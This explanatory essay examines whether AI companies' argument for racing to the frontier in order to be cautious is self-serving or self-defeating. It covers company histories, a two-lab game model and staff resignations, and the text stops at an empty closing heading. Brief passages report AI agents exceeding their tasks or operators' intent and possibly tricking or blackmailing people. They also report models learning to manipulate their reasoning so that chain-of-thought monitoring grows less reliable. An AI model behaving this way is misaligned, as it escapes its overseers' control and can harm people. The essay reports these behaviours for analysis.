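# Racing ahead in order to be safe: whether the argument is self-serving or self-defeating

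## The argument and the companies that have made it

Several of the companies that build the most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems were founded, according to their founders, out of fear of what AI might do. The founders reasoned that somebody would build very powerful AI in any case, and that a careful company should be in the lead when it happened, because only the leader would be able to slow down at the dangerous moment. This is the lead argument. Some critics reply that it defeats itself, because each company believes that it is the careful one, and this shared belief drives the race that all of them want to tame. Others object that it is self-serving, because the duty to humanity that its proponents claim coincides with building a very valuable company.

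### The basic terms

A frontier developer is a company that trains AI systems at or near the highest capability yet reached. Training, the long computation by which a system learns from data, takes so much computing power at the frontier that only a handful of companies can pay for it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known. Most of the founders were aiming for artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that matches people at virtually every intellectual task.

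Catastrophic risk is the chance of harm on the scale of mass death or lasting loss of human control. At a 2026 event in the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Fellows' Book Launch Series*, the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, biographer of DeepMind co-founder Demis Hassabis, described two main routes to such harm. In one, people with bad intentions get hold of a powerful AI system and use it, for example, to shut down a country's infrastructure. In the other, the system turns against the people who built it.

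To reduce these risks, developers have to test a system, look for dangerous behaviour and fix what they find, and the safer version may be less capable. Researchers often call the extra time and money, and any loss of performance, the alignment tax.

A developer's lead is how long it could stop before its nearest rival caught up. A company two points ahead on some test may have a lead of a week or a year, depending on how fast its rival is moving. Spending a lead means giving up some or all of that time by delaying training or release to reduce risk.

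A developer can do extra safety work and stay in first place only if the work takes less time than its lead. Suppose a developer needs three more months to make a new system safe. If its nearest rival is six months behind, the developer finishes the work three months ahead. If the rival is one month behind, the developer finishes two months behind.

The managers of the company with the one-month lead therefore have a reason to cut the testing short. They can expect customers, investors and good engineers to drift to whoever is ahead, and they will feel that loss within weeks. The harm from a badly tested system may never come, and if it does, it will fall mostly on other people. Even careful managers may skip the work because they sincerely think the rival would be worse. Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) gives this as one of the company's main worries, saying that competitive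 races could "lead corporations or nations to deploy untrustworthy AI systems".

### The five premises

Set out in full, the lead argument runs as follows.

1. Powerful AI is coming whoever builds it. If one company stays out, others will get there, perhaps a little later.
2. Developers differ in care. Some would put more time and money into safety than others would in the same position.
3. The first to arrive shapes the outcome. Whoever builds the first very powerful system has a large say in how it behaves and who controls it.
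4. A lead can be turned into caution. A developer that is far enough ahead can stop, do the safety work and still be first.
5. We are the careful ones.

The conclusion is that "we" should race to the front.

The argument needs all five. If governments or companies could agree to stop, a worried founder might do more good by pressing for that agreement than by starting a company. If all developers were equally careful, or if the second and third to arrive mattered as much as the first, it would make little difference who won the race. And if a company had to go at full speed to stay at the front, being there would not let it be more cautious.

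Founders have seldom stated all five premises together. They have usually stressed the one that was most pressing at the time, and the "we" in the argument has changed with each new company. When they named a careless party, it was often a company that an earlier founder had presented as the responsible choice.

### DeepMind, 2010

Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. McDowell (2026) reports that Hassabis remembers giving some confused venture capitalists a two-line plan: "Step one: Solve intelligence. Step two: Use it to solve everything else." From the beginning, the founders wanted "to be the first company to build artificial general intelligence", he said in Fortune's *How Demis Hassabis is leading Google through an innovator's dilemma* (2026), and the reason he gave was that they hoped to apply it mainly to scientific problems. He gave these accounts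 in 2026, and founders tend to remember events as neater than they were. Still, DeepMind had no obvious rival to define itself against, and Hassabis recalls that nobody was talking about AI at the time.

Even so, by 2011 Legg ranked AI as the greatest risk of the century, just ahead of an engineered pathogen, and according to TIME he has since led the company's work on AGI safety. In passages from Mallaby's biography that appear in a *Book review* on the forum LessWrong, Hassabis assumes that a "singleton", meaning a single project with no competitors to race, offers the best chance of safe AI. He imagines a group of elite scientists building it in a secluded research centre.

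DeepMind needed computing power, and in early 2014 Hassabis sold the company to Google for what Mallaby puts at £400 million. He had turned down both Mark Zuckerberg of Facebook and Elon Musk, who, as Hassabis pointed out to him, had no serious computing power to offer at the time.

### OpenAI, 2015

On 25 May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up incubator Y Combinator, sent Musk an email that later became an exhibit in a lawsuit between them. Internal Tech Emails' *Elon Musk and OpenAI* reproduces the text. Altman wrote that he had been thinking about whether anyone could stop humanity from developing AI, and had concluded "almost definitely not". If it was going to happen anyway, he wrote, it seemed "good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI" whose technology would belong to the world through a nonprofit, while its staff earned something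 like start-up pay. Musk replied two hours later that this was "Probably worth a conversation".

Altman's email contains the first three premises in a few lines. The fourth, about caution, appeared in the planning that followed. In June, Altman described the mission as creating the first general AI and using it for "individual empowerment" (exhibit in Internal Tech Emails, *Sam Altman emails Elon Musk*). In November he told Musk that the bylaws would require the board's consent before the release of any technology that might compromise the safety of humanity. OpenAI (2024) published that email while fighting Musk in court. When the founders announced OpenAI in December, they wrote that once human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading laboratory willing to put "a good outcome for all" ahead of its own advantage. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on risks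 from powerful technologies, keeps a copy of the announcement.

They were almost certainly thinking of Google and Facebook. Evidence from the lawsuit shows that Musk and Altman agreed in 2015 to build AI more responsibly than the profit-driven companies controlled by Larry Page and Sergey Brin (Google) and Zuckerberg (Facebook), as The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported. Musk gave the court a more personal reason in April 2026, saying that Page had dismissed his fears about AI and accused him of favouring humans over digital life. "The reason OpenAI exists is because Larry Page called me a 'specieist'," he said, as Roytburg (2026) reports in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*. Hassabis saw the founding as a betrayal. According to Mallaby, Musk and the investor Reid Hoffman had sat in on a meeting of DeepMind's safety board and then used what they heard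 about its plans to set up a competitor.

By 2017 OpenAI's leaders were working out what it would take to be first. In July Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, wrote to Musk that the organisation had to have the best results in AI every year and secure "an overwhelming hardware advantage". He thought that with enough money it had "a real chance at setting the initial conditions under which AGI is born", and estimated that the hardware for AGI would cost under $10 billion. (Mallaby, speaking in 2026, cited leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI would need to raise about $660 billion by 2030 before it broke even.) The number of rivals was growing too. That month Musk forwarded an article about China's plan to lead the world in AI by 2030 and commented, "They will do whatever it takes to obtain what we develop."

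In September, while the founders were negotiating over a for-profit company that Musk wanted to control, Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, used the argument against Musk. They wrote to him that they shared his concern that Hassabis "could create an AGI dictatorship", and that it was therefore a bad idea to build a structure in which Musk could become a dictator himself. Musk resigned as co-chair in February 2018. In its Charter that year, OpenAI promised to stop competing with a careful project that came close to AGI first. In 2019 the nonprofit set up a profit-making arm to raise the money it needed.

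OpenAI's leaders still give the same reason for their scale. In his essay *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), the company's current chief scientist, recalls the decision around 2017 to seek far more computing power as "the only way for us to be at the frontier of AI research" and to influence AGI's effect on the world. He gives a similar reason for the company's current work on automating AI research. He also calls racing forward at all costs absurd and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become commonplace.

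### Anthropic, 2021

A group of researchers left OpenAI after a dispute with its leadership and founded Anthropic. Dario Amodei, who had been OpenAI's vice president of research, became its chief executive. The fullest early account of their reasons, *Core views on AI safety*, dates from March 2023, two years after the founding. They wrote that they had started the company because AI might change the world as much as the industrial revolution had and "we aren't confident it will go well".

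That account mentions no rival, and its main reason for building powerful systems differs slightly from the lead argument. On this view, safety researchers need to study frontier systems because the most serious problems may only appear in systems close to human level, and because many safety methods do not work on small ones. A company can meet that need by staying near the front, without having to be first or use up a lead. Anthropic's founders acknowledged that research done for the sake of safety might speed up the release of dangerous technology. But they did not want to be so cautious that the most safety-conscious researchers only ever worked on systems "far behind the frontier".

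"Core Views on AI Safety" (2023) raises the idea of using a strong position for caution when it discusses how hard safety might prove to be. If the evidence suggested that the problem was close to unsolvable, it says, Anthropic would raise the alarm, and efforts might go into safety research and "halting AI progress in the meantime". It also says that Anthropic planned to commit publicly to developing models beyond a certain capability only if safety standards could be met. Later that year this became the Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic's published policy on catastrophic risk.

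A later Anthropic text is closer to the lead argument as critics usually state it. In a passage that the Hacker News commenter kouteiheika quoted, Anthropic describes its position as "a calculated bet". It argues that if powerful AI is "coming regardless", the world is better off with safety-focused laboratories at the frontier than with the frontier left to developers who care less about safety.

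### xAI, Safe Superintelligence and the companies since

Musk started xAI in March 2023, according to OpenAI's chronology, and announced it that July. He presented it as a third option alongside Google and the OpenAI-Microsoft partnership. His stated aim was to understand the true nature of the universe, which sounds more like DeepMind's original purpose than OpenAI's. He connected this aim with safety by arguing that an AI that cared about understanding the universe would be unlikely to destroy humanity, because people are an interesting part of it.

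Testifying in 2026, Musk gave a different account of what makes a developer safe. According to Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026), he argued that AI would end up "killing us all" unless it was kept away from people who hoped to profit from it, and that the builders of AGI should be "unencumbered by having to create financial returns". He later acknowledged that xAI, which his rocket company SpaceX had by then acquired, was for-profit.

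Sutskever left OpenAI in May 2024 and founded Safe Superintelligence with Daniel Gross and Daniel Levy a month later. In a short founding statement, they named superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human, as the company's only product. They planned to advance capabilities as fast as possible while making sure that safety stayed ahead. They named no opponent, but they wanted to avoid the product cycles and short-term commercial pressure that the other companies in this history worked under. They meant to protect themselves from haste by selling nothing along the way, so their plan depended less on a lead over rivals than OpenAI's had.

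Scientists have continued to leave the large laboratories to start companies, but not all of them have cited the dangers of AI as a reason. Mira Murati, formerly OpenAI's chief technology officer, launched Thinking Machines Lab in February 2025, arguing that too few people understood how the most advanced systems worked. The company said that knowledge of how to train these systems was concentrated in a few top laboratories, and it proposed to publish more of its own research and build AI that people could adapt to their own needs.

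## The case for a careful developer at the frontier

Taken strictly, the lead argument requires the careful company to be first, but many of the benefits its defenders claim do not. A company in second or third place can still study the newest kinds of system, advise legislators and hire good safety researchers, as long as its models are close to the best. Critics most strongly attack the claimed benefits that do depend on being first, because a company that must be first gives every rival a reason to hurry.

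Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charitable funder Open Philanthropy, has defended the idea for years. In a 2023 podcast interview, 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on how AI could take over the world*, he listed four things humanity needs for the arrival of advanced AI to go well: alignment research (work on making AI systems do what people intend), standards and monitoring, information security, and a successful, careful AI company. He joined Anthropic in 2025. That July, in 80,000 Hours' *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, he argued that only a company competing at the frontier can use some ways of reducing the risk.

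### What a company can do from near the front

The oldest claim is that safety research requires access to large models. Anthropic also argued in 2023 that researchers have to watch how a safety method changes as models grow, because they are mainly concerned with models that do not exist yet. It added that if large models turn out to be very dangerous, the world will need compelling evidence, which probably only work on large models can supply. In *The Checklist*, the Anthropic researcher Sam Bowman lists ways a company could lose access to such models, such as failing to get enough computing power, botching a major training run or missing a shift to a new kind of system.

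Pachocki's essay contains a good example of research that depended on access. In mid-2023 OpenAI got its first convincing results with reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. If developers reward such a model only for its results, it has no direct incentive to keep a bad plan out of the steps, and researchers can read them to see what it is doing. This technique, called chain-of-thought monitoring, made no sense before reasoning models existed. When OpenAI released its first one, o1-preview, it hid the steps from users, mainly to avoid pressure to train them. Pachocki reports that the technique is now becoming less reliable, partly because newer models are better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing anything down. A company some months behind OpenAI could have done the same research some months later, so being first adds only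 a little here.

Karnofsky puts a lot of weight on safety measures that cost little. He said he learned this from Open Philanthropy's work on farm animals. Campaigners who asked grocers and fast-food chains to promise to use only cage-free eggs got many promises quickly, and he thinks the companies have kept at least half of them. Attempts to change the law ran into fights over every line. The promises came easily because somebody had first worked out a standard that was both cheap and useful. He wants AI companies to do the equivalent. His example is Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers, filters that make it much harder to "jailbreak" a model, or trick it into ignoring its restrictions. He said that getting the filters to work took a good deal of effort, and making them cheap enough for other companies to adopt took more. A company with paying customers finds out what a measure really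 costs, which a nonprofit would find hard to do. But the gain is small unless rivals adopt the measure too.

A company near the front can also influence the law. Legislators want to know how a rule would affect business and the economy, and Karnofsky thinks companies have an advantage in answering that, although nonprofits seem more neutral. In *Policy on the AI Exponential* (2026), Amodei credits Anthropic with helping to pass SB 53 in California, the RAISE Act in New York and SB 315 in Illinois. These laws make developers disclose their safety procedures and report serious incidents. He had favoured this approach because in 2023 and 2024 nobody knew enough about the risks to write stricter laws well.

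Amodei now wants binding rules. Under a proposal that Anthropic published with his essay, qualified outsiders would test every model above a certain amount of computation for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block a model that posed unacceptable risks. Amodei is describing his own company's influence, and the state laws had other supporters, so it is hard to know how much difference Anthropic made, though it did not need the best model in the world to get a hearing.

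Karnofsky argued that a company can do all this and still compete because its commitment to safety helps it hire. He said many of the best people at Anthropic work there precisely because they want to put extra resources into safety (the "alignment tax"). Their talent gives the company some slack to use on safety, which attracts more people like them. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, for example, wrote in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* (2025) that he felt more comfortable joining Anthropic than he would have felt at some of its competitors, because of its attitude to safety. He decided to join even though he took seriously the worry that Anthropic already employs too many of the people who care about AI safety, which may leave governments and nonprofits short of them and make people less willing to criticise the company.

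### Warnings and defences

Being in the lead matters more for warnings, because a company that can show people a system is more likely to convince them than one that can only describe what such a system might do. Amodei's example is Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that he thinks showed that frontier models could disrupt the financial sector, critical infrastructure and national security. He also thinks it settled whether AI matters strategically, and he sees policymakers becoming more willing to act. Carlsmith adds that a leading company's warnings are unusually credible, so it should choose them carefully.

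Still, a developer three months behind could have given much the same warning three months later. Being first gains those months, which could be valuable if people use them to prepare. But the leader has also brought the danger forward by building the model.

Pachocki calls defence the strongest argument he sees for continuing to train much smarter models quickly. He writes that AI systems are becoming superhuman at breaking into computers, and that some people will instruct them to do harm. He expects such agents to go beyond what their operators intended, and to bargain with, trick or blackmail people. In his view, defenders will need powerful AI of their own to secure infrastructure, stop hostile agents in real time and invent new kinds of protection. He sees a narrow window now for using the best available models to tighten the security of critical systems.

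For this purpose, the best models defenders have must be ahead of the best models attackers have. It matters much less which careful company is ahead, provided it lets the people who run power grids and banks use its model. The defending AI also has to behave well, and Pachocki's own evidence on this is mixed. In an incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents held back from manipulating people but did other things that were outside their task and against the spirit of the values OpenAI had taught them.

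### What only the leader can do

A company can keep a worse one out of the lead only by holding the lead itself. A company in second place can offer customers and governments an alternative, but it does not decide how the first very powerful system behaves.

Defenders usually argue for this benefit by asking what would happen if the careful company left. Karnofsky said that Anthropic's rivals would be delighted, because their chances of winning would rise and they could more easily hire people who want to be at the frontier. He thought that if everyone who shares his fears stayed away from AI companies, progress would slow slightly because some talented people would no longer contribute, but the remaining companies would take the investment and much of the talent.

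That is why he rejects the usual comparison with a prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two people does better by betraying the other, though both would be better off if neither did. He said some of the companies in the race do not believe in the risk or do not mind it, so they have no hidden wish to slow down that an agreement could bring out. In his view, racing against them is no more a betrayal than fighting back against tigers in the wilderness.

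Anthropic makes a version of this argument in the introduction to its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026). It warns that if one developer paused to put safety measures in place while others went ahead without strong ones, the least careful companies would decide how fast the field moved, and the careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research. Anthropic uses this argument to explain why it no longer promises to meet its most demanding standards regardless of what others do. It also says that the situation it describes has not yet arisen.

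Carlsmith's *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026) uses a simple model to show what the argument depends on. Two countries are racing to build superintelligence. If yours wins, there is a 50 per cent chance of human extinction, and otherwise your side shapes the world. If the other country wins, the chance of extinction is 60 per cent, and otherwise the other side shapes the world. When you know that your rival will race, you should race too, since winning lowers the risk of extinction and gives you the outcome you prefer if humanity survives.

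Now suppose that both countries hold back, that the risk falls to 10 per cent, and that the result is a compromise between them. Say extinction has a value of 0, a world shaped by your side has a value of 1, and the compromise has a value of *w*. If your rival holds back, holding back is worth 0.9*w* to you and racing is worth 0.5, so racing is better only when *w* is less than about 0.56. The numbers are invented, but the example shows that the case for denying a rival the lead can be sound when the rival is certain to race and still be bad when it might not.

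A developer also has to be in first place to "burn" a lead, Carlsmith's term for using it to slow down. He distinguishes this from dropping out of the race, which means slowing down even though others will overtake you. A company in second place that stops for three months to make a model safer falls further behind. Even the leader may not have much time to slow down, Carlsmith notes, if everyone is racing to gain a lead that they mean to use for caution.

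A defender can therefore keep much of the case without the premise that a company can use its lead to be more cautious. The arguments from research, hiring, influence on the law, and safety measures that take few resources don't depend on it. But she can no longer claim that her company will be able to slow down at the dangerous moment and still be first.

### The price of keeping up

Even to stay near the front, a company has to move as fast as the leaders, as OpenAI's current reasoning shows. Pachocki expects AI systems to do more and more of the research that improves them, a process known as recursive self-improvement. OpenAI has made this the focus of its research because, he writes, it is "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". The company has passed over work that could make its models better at research mathematics because it considers automated AI research more urgent.

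OpenAI's chief scientist also defends the choice on safety grounds. He argues that progress on alignment has usually come with progress on capability, and he wants to point the automated researchers at alignment. But he also says that greatly accelerating the field is not necessarily the right collective choice for researchers, and he calls for slowdowns. OpenAI is pursuing something he is not sure everyone should pursue, because if it held back, others would go ahead and it would fall behind.

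### Joining while wishing the race would stop

Carlsmith joined Anthropic in November 2025, after almost seven years at Open Philanthropy, to help write the document that sets out how its AI model, Claude, should behave. He joined despite his objections to the race. In his essay about the move, he put the probability that advanced AI destroys humanity's future in double digits, and wrote that Anthropic itself might cause the disaster or play an important part in it. He thinks that no company has an adequate plan for building superintelligence, and that a wiser world would not allow any of them to try. In his view, the benefits of advanced AI do not justify the risk at present, and the only viable justification for building it is that somebody else may do so anyway.

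Part of his case for going is that Anthropic probably does more good than harm, because frontier companies are well placed to do certain useful things and Anthropic is unusually likely to do them. His examples include sharing evidence of alarming behaviour in models, supporting the right regulations and pauses, and switching a large effort to automated alignment research at the right time. He also feels worse about the AI industry when he imagines it without Anthropic. He admits that this exercise may mislead, because Anthropic's staff would otherwise be doing something else, and its safety researchers might do more good spread across other places.

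He also doesn't think the company's overall effect settles whether he should work there. An employee normally adds to the employer's effect, good or bad, but a particular job can counteract it. He believes Evan Hubinger and Ethan Perez, who work on safety at Anthropic, are right to be there. He thinks the same of some people at companies he considers more likely to do harm than Anthropic.

Some advocates of restraint reply that people who want AI development to slow down should press for that from outside. Carlsmith supports a well-designed international halt on superintelligence until people understand far better how to build it safely. But he argues that a halt mostly gives people more time for safety research, which somebody still has to do. People inside the companies can also help bring about restraint, for instance by producing credible evidence of danger. Another suggestion is that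 Anthropic should act as it would want every company to act, and therefore stop. Carlsmith answers, much as Karnofsky does, that statements by some other companies suggest they would continue whatever anyone else did, so Anthropic's choice is not linked to theirs in the way the suggestion requires.

Both men also had personal reasons. Carlsmith thought his background in philosophy suited the work on Claude's character, although he gives some weight to the objection that the greatest danger comes from AI systems that disobey a document describing their intended character, however well written it is. Karnofsky is married to Anthropic's president and co-founder. He said nobody would have seen him as independent at a nonprofit, so he would have had the drawbacks of a company connection without a nonprofit's neutrality.

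### What the defenders concede

Karnofsky's marriage gives him a large financial stake in Anthropic's success, and he says himself that he is not a neutral party. He also concedes much of the critics' case. He rates humanity's handling of AI as close to 0 out of 10. He would like the whole field to slow down, and accepts that safety-minded people who work on capabilities speed it up a little. He sees no way to reach a low level of risk without government policy.

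He describes trying to win while trying to be good as a "thin line". A few years earlier he was not sure that anyone could walk it, and thought Anthropic might have to choose between becoming irrelevant and behaving like everyone else. He believes it has avoided both so far, but says this may not last. When the interviewer suggested that fiercer competition might soon absorb nearly all of Anthropic's resources, he called that "a very strong possibility". He advises outsiders to judge a company on everything it has done, never on a single promise or governance mechanism. He said that those who cannot do that should not trust any AI company, and that they can do useful safety work without trusting one.

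Anthropic conceded in 2023 that its view of AI's future might be wrong and might have been biased by its own work on AI development. Carlsmith thinks there may come a time when Anthropic should drop out of the race, and he wishes he were more confident that it would do so against its commercial momentum. He is wary of any argument for the company that depends on it doing the right thing when that would significantly hurt its commercial success, and more so if the damage would be crippling.

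## The objection that the argument defeats itself

Even if the managers of a leading company would stop at the dangerous moment, whatever the consequences for themselves, the lead argument could still fail, because their rivals can make the same argument. Critics say that when several companies each believe they are the careful one, they use up the leads that were supposed to allow them to be cautious.

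In the earlier example, a developer has time for three months of safety work because the next company is six months behind. But the second company's managers also accept the lead argument, and they think they are the careful ones. They believe a careless company is six months away from deciding humanity's future, so they have a duty to catch up. They buy more chips and shorten their testing, and the lead falls to four months. The first company's managers now see a careless rival gaining on them, so they hurry too. When the dangerous system is ready, the lead may be down to one month, but the safety work still takes three. Both companies have also reached this point sooner than they otherwise would have, which leaves less time for safety research that didn't require a lead.

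The objection doesn't depend on anyone being greedy or dishonest. Each manager does what seems safest, given what they believe about the others, and may be right to do so once the others are racing. But critics argue that everyone would have been safer if nobody had followed the argument.

Some people think the leads have already become too short. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), a pseudonymous LessWrong post, describes Anthropic's plan as racing to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, then pausing to use its lead for alignment research. The post estimates that this lead will be less than a month.

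### The security dilemma

In 1950 the political scientist John Herz called a similar problem between states the "security dilemma." A government that fears attack buys weapons to defend itself. A neighboring government can see the weapons but not the intention behind them, so it buys weapons too, and the first government takes this as proof that it was right to be afraid. Both have spent a great deal and neither is safer. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the dilemma is worst when attacking is easier than defending and when nobody can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

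AI companies seem to meet both conditions. If the first company to build a very powerful system shapes the outcome, as the lead argument assumes, waiting is risky, much as it is when an enemy can gain by striking first. And a careful company that trains a bigger model so that it can be cautious later looks much the same to outsiders as a reckless company that does it for the money.

The comparison with states is not exact, because states mostly fear each other, while the founders of AI companies say they fear a disaster that would kill everyone, including their own staff. That ought to make it easier for the founders to stop together, provided they believe one another.

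Herz's original version applies between countries. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, calls for slower progress but warns that not building AI at all could leave it to authoritarian powers. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, agrees that the United States cannot simply stop while China continues, but he asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. Chinese officials who expected to fall that far behind would have the same reason to hurry that Amodei gives Americans.

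### Two labs that fear the same thing

A small example with made-up numbers can make the mechanism precise. It is much simpler than published race models.

Two labs are trying to build the first very powerful AI, and the people who run them care only about avoiding catastrophe. Each lab can either work steadily or race. The winner's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a catastrophe if the lab worked steadily, and a 15 per cent chance if it raced, because it skipped some safety work. A lab that races alone wins 90 per cent of the time. If both make the same choice, each wins half the time.

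If the labs also distrust each other, the people in each believe that their rival is less careful and that a win for the rival would add 20 percentage points to the risk. They therefore put the risk at 30 per cent if a steady rival wins and 35 per cent if a racing rival wins.

If both labs work steadily, each estimates an even chance of a 10 per cent risk or a 30 per cent risk, which averages 20 per cent. If only your lab races, your estimate is 0.9 × 15 + 0.1 × 30 = 16.5 per cent. If only the rival races, it is 0.9 × 35 + 0.1 × 10 = 32.5 per cent. If both race, it is the average of 15 and 35, or 25 per cent.

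| What the labs do | Risk as you see it | Real risk if the labs are alike |
|---|---|---|
| Both work steadily | 20% | 10% |
| Only yours races | 16.5% | 14.5% |
| Only the rival races | 32.5% | 14.5% |
| Both race | 25% | 15% |

If the rival works steadily, racing lowers the risk you see from 20 to 16.5 per cent. If the rival races, racing lowers it from 32.5 to 25. Racing is therefore the better choice for you in both cases, and your rival reasons the same way. So both race, and both see a risk of 25 per cent, when they would have seen 20 if both had worked steadily. If the labs are in fact equally careful, the real risk has risen from 10 to 15 per cent, and each is still as likely to win as the other.

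It doesn't help much if one lab is right that the other is less safe. Suppose one lab really is safer by the full 20 points. If it raced alone, the real risk would fall from 20 to 16.5 per cent, as the lead argument implies. But if the other lab wrongly believes the same about itself, it races too, and the real risk is 25 per cent.

The result depends on the gap in trust, *g*, which is how many points of risk each lab thinks a rival's win adds. Against a steady rival, a lab estimates the risk at 14.5 + 0.1*g* if it races and 10 + 0.5*g* if it doesn't, so racing looks safer when *g* is more than 11.25. Against a racing rival, it estimates the risk at 15 + 0.5*g* if it races and 14.5 + 0.9*g* if it doesn't, so racing looks safer when *g* is more than 1.25.

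Racing is therefore always the best choice when the gap is above 11.25 points, and working steadily is always best when it is below 1.25 points. Between those values, each lab does best by doing what it expects the other to do. With a gap of 8 points, both labs can work steadily if each expects the other to, but a convincing rumour that one has started to race could lead both to race.

Whatever the gap, both labs think the risk is five points lower when both work steadily than when both race. Both would therefore gain from an agreement whose terms they could check, even if each still thought the other reckless. This holds only because they care about nothing except avoiding catastrophe, and a lab that also wanted money or glory might refuse the agreement.

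The thresholds also depend on how much safety a racing lab gives up. If racing added 10 points to the winner's risk instead of 5, both thresholds would double, and labs with a 20-point gap could work steadily as long as each trusted the other to do the same. If racing added nothing, the race would do no harm in this example.

A defender of the companies can press this last point. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are “gambling with our lives”* that executives at OpenAI and Anthropic have denied any inherent conflict between safety and capability, because more powerful models seem to follow users' intentions better most of the time. But when such models go wrong, the consequences can be more severe.

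### Running across thin ice

Katja Grace, who surveys AI researchers about the future of their field, questioned the idea of an AI arms race in a 2023 essay for TIME. In a classic arms race, she wrote, each side spends money on weapons without gaining an advantage, but a side that stops will lose. Still, one side could in theory get ahead and win. With AI, "the winner may be advanced AI itself", in which case rushing can be the losing move.

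She listed several factors that decide whether hurrying makes sense, including how much safety a slower pace adds, how far one party's safety work protects everyone, and how others respond. She also asked whether coming second would be a small loss or a major disaster. In the two-lab example, a slower pace adds 5 points and a rival's win subtracts 20. With different numbers, working steadily can be the better choice.

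Grace preferred to compare the situation to a crowd standing on thin ice, with riches on the far shore. They could all reach the riches by stepping carefully. But one person thinks that a sprint might break the ice, that Bob may sprint anyway, and that "I can sprint more carefully than Bob". That person may be right about Bob, but being right doesn't help much if Bob is thinking the same thing.

Grace concluded that going slowly could be the best individual action, but this is true only under some conditions. If coming second would be a disaster and rivals are sure to run, her own list of factors can favour running. Her argument for talking to rivals is stronger. People can make commitments and check that others keep them, or ask governments for rules, and she thought they had hardly begun to try.

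### Do the racers really think this way?

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who want to halt the development of superintelligence, doubt that the reasoning in the two-lab example is the main driver of the race. They discuss it in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. An engineer at OpenAI might think that the company will probably destroy the world whether or not she works there, and that if it closed, Google would do it instead. Meanwhile, she earns a large salary and has interesting work. Yudkowsky and Soares find some truth in this reasoning and quote Musk, who said in 2025 that he had realised "it's happening whether I do it or not" and would rather be a participant than a spectator.

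Still, they call this kind of explanation "somewhat overdoing things". They think ordinary human failings matter more. People get used to enormous risks, become too attached to their own solutions, and talk about extinction without really feeling what it would mean. They point out that bridge engineers generally aim for less than a 1 in 100,000 chance of serious structural failure over fifty years. By comparison, Amodei has put the chance of a civilisation-scale catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent.

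If Yudkowsky and Soares are right, more trust between the companies would not be enough to end the race, because their leaders also underestimate the danger of their own systems. In the two-lab example, a little optimism about its own risk can push a lab to race as much as a lot of suspicion of its rival. A lab that thinks racing adds only 1 point to its own risk, when it really adds 5, will always want to race once the gap in trust is more than 2.25 points.

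They also suggest a way to judge whether people mean what they say. Someone who thought that both losing the race and winning it were likely to be terrible would at least bring up an international treaty. Soares takes this further in a LessWrong post, *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026). He is not confident about whether it is moral to build a technology that threatens everyone because you think you can do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who takes on that responsibility must also do everything they can to "change the circumstances".

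### A resignation and an answer

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026 in a series of posts on X that reached more than 100 million people within a day. He had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic working on pretraining, the first large stage of training a model. CTech's *Gambling with our lives* quotes the posts at length. He wrote that many people at OpenAI had not grasped how much was at stake. People at Anthropic had, he wrote, but "they believe no one else will act responsibly, so they must do it themselves". He called accepting the race "a hubristic gamble" and thought that a private company should not launch it.

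Coxon's account is better evidence of how people at Anthropic reason than of what that reasoning has led them to do. He had been there for only four months, as he told Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and had not seen the company compromise on safety to outlast its competitors. He worried about what would come next, because "If you're under pressure to race, you have to cut corners". He also described what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China, which could help people justify pushing ahead. If he is right, the gap in trust is wider than it should be.

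Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied "Jacob is correct here" in a public post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans*. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10 per cent, though this is a personal estimate and other researchers put the risk much lower. He believed Anthropic was trying its best but did not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence and was not "clearly on track to". His remark about the plan matters for the lead argument because extra months are worth less to a developer that doesn't yet know how to make its system safe.

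Hubinger stayed at Anthropic. According to Nolan, Samuel Marks, another researcher there, said companies keep building in spite of such fears because of commercial pressure and worry about "less responsible" competitors. Only the worry about competitors belongs to the lead argument, and it is hard for outsiders, and perhaps even for the people involved, to say how much each reason counts.

paddo (2026) reports in *I Agree With Jacob* that Amodei told CNN he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. The blogger points out that they agreed about the danger but disagreed about the remedy. Coxon thought that preventing a global race might require a temporary ban on improving models' capabilities, while Amodei wanted a slower pace but no halt to training.

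Zarkesh (2026), another former employee, argues in *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* that the race also keeps the distrust alive. Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by saying that it doesn't trust others to lead. Zarkesh argues that this gives it an incentive to think badly of Altman and OpenAI, because the more charitably its people judged their competitors, the harder it would be to justify their own speed. In the two-lab example the gap in trust is fixed, but if Zarkesh is right, racing gives each lab a reason to keep it large.

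Zarkesh recalls that Anthropic was at first unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. It later aimed to stay near the frontier without speeding up progress, and eventually came to see pushing ahead as desirable. But Zarkesh also credits the company with real sacrifices, including delaying its next big pretraining run. That delay is hard to reconcile with the strictest version of the objection, which holds that nobody in the race can ever act cautiously.

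### When one company's restraint changes little

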